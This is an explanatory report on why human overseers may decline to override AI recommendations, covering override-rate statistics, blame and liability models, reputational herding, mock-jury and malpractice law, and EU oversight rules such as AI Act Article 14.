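# Why human overseers may become unwilling to override AI recommendations

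## What it means to override an AI recommendation

In human oversight of AI, a computer system proposes a decision and a person can refuse it. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and trading firms all use some form of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and divides it into monitoring the system and intervening when something looks wrong. An override is an intervention in which the responsible person makes a decision that differs from the AI system's recommendation. How often people do this varies widely. Overrides are rare in some public agencies in Spain and Poland, for instance, and frequent among American bail judges.

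In Germany's breast-cancer screening program, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds them suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to call her back for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 radiologists who could choose for each examination whether to use an AI product called Vara MG. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. When using the software, a radiologist first reads the images with no hint of where to look. If the radiologist finds nothing but the software has rated the images highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspect region. The radiologist then looks again and either accepts the alert or overrides the software by rejecting it.

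That alert combines a prediction with a recommendation. A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, here that the images show cancer. A recommendation is a proposed action, here to stop treating the images as clear. A person can doubt a prediction but can override only a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool for head scans that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A doctor who sees a score of 30% has nothing to override until someone, perhaps the hospital, specifies what to do at that score.

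The override rate is the share of recommendations that the responsible person does not follow. From July 2021 to February 2023, the German radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156 of them, an override rate of 52%. The 1,077 alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Careful doctors who dismiss false alarms could have this override rate, since fewer than one in five of even the accepted alerts ended in a cancer diagnosis, but so could doctors who reject correct alerts and miss tumours.

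### What an override rate leaves out

Whether an override was a good decision depends on whether the recommendation was correct. A person can follow or override a recommendation that is correct or incorrect, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all four. The researchers asked 240 adults with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI model on each car. Three automotive experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers picked listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75% of them. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions.

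| | Person follows the recommendation | Person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct | Correct acceptance: 54.2% | Wrong override: 20.8% |
| Recommendation is wrong | Wrong acceptance: 15.3% | Correct override: 9.7% |

Other writers use different names for the two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this behaviour, calls accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance".

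The participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations, and about two thirds of those overrides were wrong. Their final decisions were right 63.9% of the time. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 75% of the time, but they would have caught none of the AI's errors.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict overrode it 35% of the time and were right in 61.8% of cases. A second group also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. They overrode it 26% of the time and were right in 66.9% of cases, but they caught 35.4% of the AI's wrong recommendations, against 43.8% in the first group. With a sample this size, the drop in catches could be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the extra information helped people tell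 good advice from bad. The second group may have been right more often because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses a small calculation to show that two overseers with the same override rate can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 20 of 30 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overrides it in ten, a rate of one third. All 30 final decisions are correct if the reviewer overrides the AI's ten errors, but only ten are correct if the reviewer overrides ten recommendations that were right.

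There is also the matter of what to count. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only over cases in which the person and the AI would have answered differently:

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

A human overrides an AI when the final decision differs from the AI's recommendation. If the human's own judgment matches the recommendation, the final decision doesn't show whether the human deferred to the AI. Two benefit offices could each override 4 recommendations in 100 when only the second has a problem with deference. In the first, caseworkers privately disagree with the system in 5 cases out of 100 and give way in 1. In the second, they disagree in 40 and give way in 36.

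This explains part of the high figure from the German clinics. An alert appears only after a radiologist has called the images clear, so every alert marks a disagreement, and the radiologists accepted the alert 48% of the time. The same software also tags many examinations as normal before anyone reads them. Eisemann and colleagues report that only about 5% of these examinations went on to a conference, and in some of those the reader who raised the concern may never have seen the tag. In most of the other 95%, the radiologist and the software presumably agreed.

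A low override rate does not by itself show that oversight has failed. A nominal veto is a power to override that exists on paper but that people hardly ever use, even when the system is wrong. It is hard to establish that people rarely override the system when it is wrong, because few organisations know which of their system's recommendations were wrong.

### Why a person might follow a wrong recommendation

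An overseer who follows a mistaken AI recommendation may not have noticed the error, may have noticed it but lacked the time, information or authority to act, or may have noticed it and been able to act but preferred not to. Only the last case is unwillingness, the subject of this report. People often mistake the other two for it because in all three cases a decision log shows that the overseer followed the recommendation.

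Failure to notice errors is the explanation psychologists have studied most. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly weighing contrary evidence. But people can also miss errors while working hard to find them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents doing programming work. Some tested the programs and looked over the results yet still missed a hidden defect, because they had not made the particular check that would reveal it. Overseers also sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

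Oversight can fail even when overseers are willing to override a recommendation, because they may lack the means to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives examples. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Many doctors using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments, did not have the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge a suggestion with confidence.

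An overseer may be unwilling to override a recommendation even after judging it to be wrong. Suppose a radiologist re-examines the region the software has marked and is fairly sure it is a harmless shadow. The radiologist has time to reject the alert and sole authority to do so. But rejecting it would leave a record that a named doctor dismissed a software warning of cancer, whereas accepting it would only send one more case to the conference, so the radiologist accepts. This differs from automation bias because the radiologist weighed the evidence about the scan properly, but also took into account the record that a rejection would leave.

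The EDPS notes that operators may decide against an override because they fear the consequences, particularly if the recommendation later proves correct. It treats this fear, like missing authority, as a lack of "perceived agency". It is useful to separate the two because they call for different remedies. Written authority helps an operator who has none, but does little for one who already has it and expects to be penalised for using it. Both problems can occur in the same workplace, as in the Polish job centres where the EDPS found heavy workloads, limited training and managers who discouraged overrides.

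One way to distinguish unwillingness from other reasons for accepting a recommendation is to change only the consequences. If someone with the same case and the same time to review it rejects a recommendation in private but accepts it when their name is attached to the decision, the cause is what they expect to happen afterwards. Few studies make this comparison. Participants in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues received a flat fee and no customer could sue them, so their wrong acceptances provide evidence about judgment but little about fear. In the German screening data, some of the 1,077 alerts must have been accepted because a second look revealed a real lesion, and others may have been accepted because that felt safer, but the count cannot separate the two.

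Three pressures could make a capable overseer unwilling:

- **Legal liability.** A doctor who rejects a correct warning may be easier to sue than one who follows a mistaken one. Where a wrong override costs the overseer more than a wrong acceptance with the same harm, blame is asymmetric, and the safer course for the overseer is to agree.
- **The performance gap**, which is the measured difference in accuracy between the AI system and the people who oversee it. In a yes-or-no decision, if the AI is right more often than the overseer, then on average it is also right in most of their disagreements. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony in 1983: organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.
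- **Institutional blame.** Employers and the public may be harsher on a person who went against the system than on one who went along with it. The EDPS concludes that operators can use their power only if they do not fear repercussions from their own organisation.

Deferring to an AI is often sensible when it has better judgment than the overseer. An overseer seldom knows that a recommendation is wrong and usually only doubts it. The AI's good track record is a fair reason to discount that doubt, but overseers who discount every doubt also discount the well-founded ones that the veto is meant for.

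### Why governments rely on the veto

Public agencies want consistent decisions, and citizens also want decisions that take account of their circumstances. An algorithm is meant to provide consistency, but many people object to letting a fixed formula decide bail or benefits. Having a person make the final decision seems to offer both. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that take this approach, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argues that these policies assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms, when most research suggests they cannot do so reliably. According to Green, the policies therefore give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for a bad system onto front-line staff. Green's evidence is mostly about people's ability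 to check algorithms, but the point about responsibility is also relevant to their willingness to override them, because a caseworker who will be blamed for a decision has a reason to consider which decision is easiest to defend.

The European Union has written the veto into law in most detail. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. According to the text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

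- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

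A companion provision, Article 26, requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also sees a weakness in enforcement, because a regulator can see that a firm appointed and trained someone but can hardly tell whether that person is able to overturn an output.

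Article 14 covers the three explanations above unevenly. Its clause on automation bias addresses errors that people fail to notice, though people can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it. Its requirements on training and authority address cases where overseers lack the means to override. It does not address what happens to an overseer who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

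These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were behind schedule. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include, according to the National Law Review, those used for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, must now comply by 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

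Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. Under the official guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

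On that reading, a veto that exists in name only does not count, whatever the reason the reviewer never uses it. However, the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledged that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. The European Commission has also proposed amending the article as part of a wider revision of EU data law, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi, found that a draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop the change. By June 2026, the revision was moving to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

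## Models of the decision to override

An overseer must decide whether to override a recommendation without knowing whether it is wrong. Decision theory models this choice by weighing the consequences of each possible mistake by its probability. Let q be the probability the overseer assigns, after looking at the case, to the recommendation being wrong. Suppose there are only two options, so that an override is right whenever the recommendation is wrong. If accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one do equal harm, and neither brings blame, the overseer makes the fewest mistakes by overriding whenever q exceeds 0.5.

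Blame moves that threshold. Let B_o be the personal cost to the overseer of a wrong override and B_a the personal cost of a wrong acceptance, counting lawsuits, discipline and embarrassment. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × B_o, and accepting has an expected cost of q × B_a. An overseer who minimises personal cost overrides when

q > B_o / (B_o + B_a)

If B_o and B_a are equal, the threshold stays at 0.5. If B_o is four times B_a, the threshold rises to 0.8, and an overseer who is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong will follow it anyway. Experiments with mock juries give a hint of how large B_o might be for doctors.

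Most overseers also care about the patient or the defendant. If they give the harm from either mistake a weight of H, the threshold becomes (H + B_o) / (2H + B_o + B_a). Suppose the blame for a wrong override, B_o, is 4 and the blame for wrongly accepting the AI's recommendation, B_a, is 1. An overseer who gives the harm a weight of 10 then overrides when the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds 0.56, close to the 0.5 that would apply without blame. For an overseer who gives it a weight of 1, the threshold is 0.71. Unequal blame therefore distorts decisions badly only when it is large relative to the overseer's concern for the outcome.

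### Why people override a better AI less often

The value of q depends on how often the AI errs and on how well the overseer's doubts separate wrong recommendations from right ones. For example, an overseer might doubt 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. The table shows the results for this overseer over 1,000 recommendations.

| AI's error rate | Doubts about wrong recommendations | Doubts about right recommendations | Share of doubts that are justified |
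|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The overseer is equally good at spotting errors in all three rows. When the AI errs in 20% of cases, a doubt is as likely to be wrong as right. When it errs in 5%, acting on every doubt would correct 40 errors but create 190 new ones. With the 10 errors the overseer missed, that makes 200 mistakes, compared with 50 if the overseer accepted every recommendation. An overseer who cares only about making correct decisions will therefore stop acting on doubts of this quality as the AI improves, and the override rate can fall from as much as 32% to zero even if no one fears blame.

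Overseers have a further reason not to override if a wrong override brings more blame (B_o) than accepting a wrong recommendation (B_a). An overseer who doubts 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones has doubts of strength 80/20, or 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a doubted recommendation is wrong are this strength multiplied by the odds that any recommendation is wrong. The overseer overrides when the result exceeds B_o / B_a. If both mistakes bring equal blame, overriding requires a doubt of strength above 19 when the AI errs in 5% of cases, and above 99 when it errs in 1%. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, these thresholds rise to 76 and 396. An overseer with doubts of strength 4 would then override only an AI that was wrong more than half the time.

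These numbers change substantially when the overseer has information the system lacks. Suppose a caseworker recognises that a file has mixed up two people with the same name. If such evidence appears in 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong and only one in a thousand of those it gets right, its strength is 800. Even if the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the recommendation then has an 89% chance of being wrong, which is above the 0.8 threshold. An average error rate can also mislead. An AI that errs in 1% of all cases might err in 30% of some unusual group, and for a case in that group the original, weaker doubt is right 63% of the time. An overseer for whom both kinds of error are equally bad should act on that doubt, but one who faces fourfold blame for a wrong override will not.

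Whether to override also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When software recommends treating a mammogram as clear, wrongly accepting the recommendation means missing a tumour, which is far worse than the unnecessary second look that follows a wrong override. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, overriding it at every doubt does less harm overall than always accepting its recommendation, provided a wrong acceptance is more than 4.75 times as harmful as a wrong override.

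The fixed rates of 80% and 20% are a simplification. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in experiments that as targets became rarer, data labelers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. If overseers behave the same way, they will doubt a more accurate AI less often and catch a smaller share of its remaining errors, though each doubt may be more reliable than the table suggests. Fear of blame could also affect whether overseers doubt the AI in the first place. Gaube and colleagues argue that the negative consequences that overseers expect from errors and interventions shape how they interpret warning signs. If so, an overseer who fears making a wrong override may see less reason to override.

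An overseer who sensibly accepts nearly every recommendation has little effect on outcomes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure how much a person contributes to the outcomes of a partly automated system. It found that this contribution is often small, even when the person has major functions to perform. Someone can have full authority to override and full legal responsibility while barely changing the results. The model assumes that the abilities of the person and the system are known and stable, which is seldom true of a new AI product.

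### The cost of looking for errors

In the example above, doubts arise without any effort by the overseer. In practice, overseers usually have to look for errors, and they decide how hard to look before they decide whether to override. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this as a search. If an AI-drafted document contains an error, the reviewer needs five minutes on average to find it. Repairing it then takes ten minutes, but an error that the reviewer misses takes up 600 minutes later. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should spend about 16 minutes checking each draft if the AI errs in 20% of them, nine minutes if it errs in 5%, and less than one if it errs in 1%. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

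That reviewer counts everyone's losses from a missed error. If a reviewer expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, or 60 minutes, the same formula gives a cut-off of 10%, and the reviewer will not check an AI that errs in 5% of drafts. A reviewer who expects to lose little from a wrong acceptance may therefore never develop the doubt that would lead them to consider overriding the AI.

Trusting the AI too much has a similar effect. In Lijo's example, reviewers who believe that the error rate is a tenth of its true value save about 12 minutes on each draft but later lose 33.5 minutes to the errors they missed, provided that the AI errs often enough for them to do some checking. The exact figures depend on an assumption about how quickly searching turns up errors, but under any such assumption, reviewers who trust the AI too much check no more and miss no fewer errors than well-informed ones.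 Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, which let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, and in none when told the true rate. The test does not show whether people respond as strongly.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who must choose between accepting the AI's answer and working out the case alone. The person earns a reward γ for a correct decision, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ on working alone. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, accepting is the better choice when

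P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a correct decision earns a reward of 1, a wrong one brings a penalty of 1, and deciding without the AI takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2. A rational person who knows they would be right 85% of the time should then accept the answer of an AI they know is right 80% of the time, because five extra percentage points of accuracy are not worth the effort. This effect shrinks as the stakes rise, so it should matter more for a reviewer with hundreds of routine files than for a surgeon with one patient.

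Employers could try to pay for vigilance, but this becomes harder as the AI improves. A reviewer who catches 80% of the AI's errors raises accuracy from 80% to 96% if the AI errs in 20% of cases, but only from 99% to 99.8% if it errs in 1%. The gain is 20 times smaller, so an employer who pays for accuracy has to pay 20 times as much per percentage point to make the same care worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The proof does not cover an employer who can observe the checking and pay for it directly. The paper builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they trace the problem to the effort people spend reviewing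 outputs that are almost always correct.

### Recommendations that change the cost of a mistake

The models so far treat the consequences of the two mistakes as fixed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright argues that a recommendation can change them. Albright models an American judge who decides whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. Requiring money is the harsh choice and may keep the person in jail. Requiring none is the lenient choice, after which the person may commit a new offence or miss a court date, either of which Albright calls misconduct.

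The judge in the model cares only about reputation. If a person released without money bail commits misconduct, the decision looks like a mistake and the judge pays a high cost. If the judge sets money bail and the person somehow gets out and commits misconduct, the harsh choice looks right and costs nothing. Keeping someone in jail has some cost to the judge, but nobody can find out whether it was necessary. The judge therefore sets money bail when

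(cost of detention / cost of misconduct after leniency) < (probability of misconduct if lenient / probability of detention if harsh)

If money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge considers misconduct after leniency five times as bad as a detention, the judge will set money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%.

In June 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending no money bail for defendants whom a scoring system rated as low or moderate risk. Judges could already obtain these ratings, so only the recommendation was new. Albright compares two theories of its effect. If the recommendation matters only as information about risk, it should change nothing, because it adds nothing to the ratings. If it also reduces the judge's loss from a mistake made by following it, lenient decisions should become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stay as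 they were for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. In the example, if the recommendation halves the judge's loss from misconduct after leniency from 5 to 2.5, the judge's cut-off moves from 10% to 20%. Defendants whose estimated risk is between those figures now go free without money bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

The second prediction fits Albright's estimate that the recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) quotes Albright's explanation that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature" rather than to the judge. In the threshold above, the law lowered B_a, the cost of wrongly accepting the recommendation.

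The first prediction depends on judges having used the ratings before 2011. Because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, Albright had to adjust the estimate for those who had previously ignored them. A rise in leniency is also not proof that blame was the cause, since either of two other effects of the law would produce the same pattern. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, if only a few words over the phone, and some may have taken the law as a sign that the state now viewed unnecessary detention more seriously.

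Albright's assumption about visible mistakes also helps to explain why overrides are common in some places and rare in others. When the recommendation is to release, a judge who wrongly overrides it jails a harmless person, and the mistake never comes to light. B_o is therefore small, the threshold is low, and the model predicts frequent overrides. When the recommendation is to detain, the hidden mistake is wrongly accepting it, so the threshold is high and the model predicts few overrides. Kentucky's law recommended only leniency, so any mistaken override there would stay hidden. Albright retells an anecdote of the opposite case from Milwaukee, where a district attorney faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

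That anecdote is about a higher B_o, and McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build their model around this side of the problem. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as ordering a test or skipping it. An unnecessary test costs c_I and a missed disease costs c_II. An organisation that cares only about these costs would want a doctor to skip the test when the probability of disease is no more than

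c_I / (c_I + c_II)

McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty, Δ_II, which the doctor suffers on missing a disease after the algorithm recommended the test. When the algorithm recommends testing, the doctor's cut-off falls to

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

If an unnecessary test carries a loss of 1, a missed disease a loss of 3 and the penalty is 4, the cut-off for testing falls from 25% to 12.5%. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at 20% after considering the algorithm's advice would order the test only because of the penalty. A corresponding penalty, Δ_I, can apply to someone who takes the safe action after the algorithm recommended the risky one. McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be smaller in many settings, because an unneeded test rarely leads to a malpractice suit.

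In one formal model of how penalties affect the decision to override an algorithm, larger penalties never make people follow recommendations less and never make decisions better from the organisation's point of view. As the penalties grow very large, people override the algorithm only when they are practically certain it is wrong. The organisation then loses the benefit of its staff's private knowledge, such as what a judge learns from a defendant's answers in court. In extreme cases the loss is so great that giving no recommendation at all would be better.

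The penalty can also come from the overseer's own feelings. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, produces the same behaviour if people treat the recommendation as their point of comparison. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains will act as though every error made by overriding the recommendation were twice as bad. This complicates the test of comparing private decisions with those made under one's name. Privacy would remove the fear of a lawsuit but not this kind of regret, so a reviewer who still follows bad advice in private may have noticed the error.

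The result that penalties always do harm assumes that the organisation and the decision-maker otherwise want the same thing. If a judge is already much harsher than the law intends, a penalty for departing from lenient recommendations may improve decisions. The result also assumes that the penalty applies only to overrides that turn out to be wrong. Some organisations make every override burdensome, for instance by requiring a long justification. An overseer who is certain that a recommendation is wrong may then follow it anyway, if the paperwork is more trouble than the personal consequences of the error. Under the simple threshold formula, an overseer who is certain would always override, as long as wrongly accepting a recommendation had some negative consequence for them. A fixed burden on every override can therefore make a veto nominal even when nobody would punish a mistaken override.

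McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation. If the decision-maker faces no penalty in those cases and understands what a missing recommendation means, some rule for withholding always makes the combined decisions at least as good as those of the algorithm or the person alone. The natural cases for withholding are those in the middle, where a recommendation adds little and the penalty still distorts the choice. The guarantee fails if people misinterpret a missing recommendation, for instance by treating it as an all-clear.

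### Reputation can work in both directions

An overseer may also worry about what a decision reveals about their skill. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how this worry can lead managers to copy one another and ignore their own valuable information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment, and the second sees what the first did. Each has a private signal about whether the investment will pay off. Smart managers receive informative signals and the others receive noise, but no manager knows which type they are. Both care only about how smart the market thinks they are once the result is known.

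The crucial assumption is that smart managers tend to receive the same signal, because they are all seeing part of the same truth. Disagreement is then a sign that at least one of the two is not smart. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out a simple version in which two smart managers always receive identical signals. Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and that the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. The first manager has declined to invest, and the second has a signal in favour. If the market expects the second manager to act on that signal honestly, it will reach these estimates of the chance that he or she is smart:

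| Second manager's choice | If it turns out right | If it turns out wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Different from the first manager | 53% | 13% | 33% |

When the second manager's signal conflicts with the first's, the two signals cancel out, so either choice is equally likely to be right. The second manager still does better by copying the first. Sharing a mistake does little harm to a manager's reputation, because smart managers are sometimes wrong together, but being wrong alone ruins it. The second manager therefore copies the first regardless of their own signal.

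The same pressure to agree arises when an AI system takes the first manager's place, provided that employers see both the recommendation and the decision, learn the result, and think that good professionals and a good AI tend to reach the same conclusions. The last condition is doubtful where an AI makes mistakes that no skilled person would make. In those cases, employers have no reason to treat agreement with the AI as a sign of skill or to excuse someone for sharing its mistake.

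In their 2000 comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that even with independent signals, the second manager will often copy the first unless success and failure were exactly equally likely at the start. In the simplest symmetric case, managers who want to look right choose whatever they believe is more likely to be right. This gives the same 0.5 rule for q, so the overseer's reputation adds nothing to the effect of the AI's accuracy. Correlated signals push the overseer beyond that point, as in the table. More complicated signals, such as one that sometimes carries no information, can also do this.

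In the model from *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision-makers with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own signals more and a bad result hurts them less. If the same holds for oversight, a senior consultant would be freer to override an AI than a doctor in training, even if both had the same doubt and the same written authority.

All these managers gain by agreeing. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, reaches the opposite result by assuming instead that workers know how skilled they are and that the best of them are more accurate than the algorithm. It would be efficient for skilled workers to use their own judgment and for the others to follow the algorithm. But then every override would mark a worker as skilled, so the less skilled would start overriding too. In the equilibrium Weitzner describes, they do so some of the time, even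 though they know the algorithm is more likely to be right. An employer has little reason to keep paying a worker who always follows the algorithm.

Workers may override an algorithm to show their skill, which produces algorithm aversion without any irrational dislike of machines. This aversion weakens as the algorithm becomes more reliable, because a needless override is then more likely to end in a visible mistake. It disappears if no worker can beat the algorithm, since an override then shows no special skill. Whether concern for reputation encourages or discourages overrides in a given workplace depends largely on whether the employer sees an override as a sign of expertise or of carelessness.

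Some overseers are also blamed for following AI recommendations. Weitzner cites a 2013 study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised advice. If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad for the overseer as a wrong override, the threshold for overriding falls to a 20% chance that the AI is wrong. Suppose the overseer doubts 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If the AI errs in 20% of cases, the overseer overrides every recommendation they doubt, even though half of those overrides will be mistakes. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, only 17% of the doubted recommendations are wrong, so the overseer accepts them.

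## Liability: court rules and mock-jury experiments

A doctor who makes a mistake risks a lawsuit. Most malpractice suits allege negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take proper care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that an injured patient in the United States or Germany must generally prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. A doctor who is treating someone clearly owes a duty, so a lawsuit over an overridden AI recommendation will often depend on whether the doctor breached that duty.

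A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the conduct that the law expects of a competent professional in the same position. A bad result alone does not prove a breach. American courts traditionally looked to custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally use. Some now ask what a "reasonable physician" would do, according to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In American trials, each side hires medical experts, and lay jurors decide whom to believe. In Germany, the court usually appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

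Custom gives little guidance when the software is new. Another test is the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. Under this formula, people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose that an AI system flags a possible brain bleed and the radiologist is 95% sure that it is a false alarm. If another scan costs $500 and a missed bleed would cause $1 million of harm, skipping the scan has an expected loss of $50,000. The radiologist would be negligent to dismiss the alert without another scan, even though the alert is probably wrong. This comparison is less useful when an AI detects patterns that no human can see because, as Htin points out, no amount of effort would then let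 the doctor verify the output.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies existing liability rules to a doctor who consults an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a patient with ovarian cancer. It considers eight cases, which differ in whether the system recommends the usual dose, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it. The doctor is liable only if they depart from the standard of care and the patient is injured as a result.

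| AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, and correct | No injury | Injury, doctor liable |
| Usual dose, but wrong | Injury, doctor not liable | No injury |
| Unusual dose, and correct | No injury | Injury, doctor not liable |
| Unusual dose, but wrong | Injury, doctor liable | No injury |

In both cases that lead to liability, the doctor gave the unusual dose and it did harm. Whether the doctor followed the AI makes no difference in itself. When the AI recommends the usual dose, a wrong override is legally worse for the doctor than a wrong acceptance, but when it recommends an unusual dose, a wrong acceptance is worse. On this account of the law, blame is therefore asymmetric, but it pushes doctors towards customary treatment rather than towards following the AI.

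Price and colleagues worried that doctors would override AI too often. They wrote that the safest way for a doctor to use AI was as a "confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. But an AI that performs better than doctors must sometimes disagree with them, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may reject its recommendations in those cases, sometimes to the patient's detriment, according to Price and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business.

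### The argument that the law will require deference

The standard of care can change as technology improves. In 2019, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law would come to require AI diagnosis in any specialty where machines were demonstrably better than doctors. If a hospital still relied on human diagnosis alone, both it and the treating doctor would then fall below the standard. If the machine working alone had a significantly better chance of success than the doctor, anyone who overrode it would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk".

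They expected the damage to go beyond individual lawsuits. With less demand for human diagnosticians, hospitals would train fewer of them. Medical databases would fill up with machine diagnoses, and a consistent error could go unnoticed because there would be few independent diagnoses to compare it with. They proposed changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They accepted that this would be expensive, since hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor.

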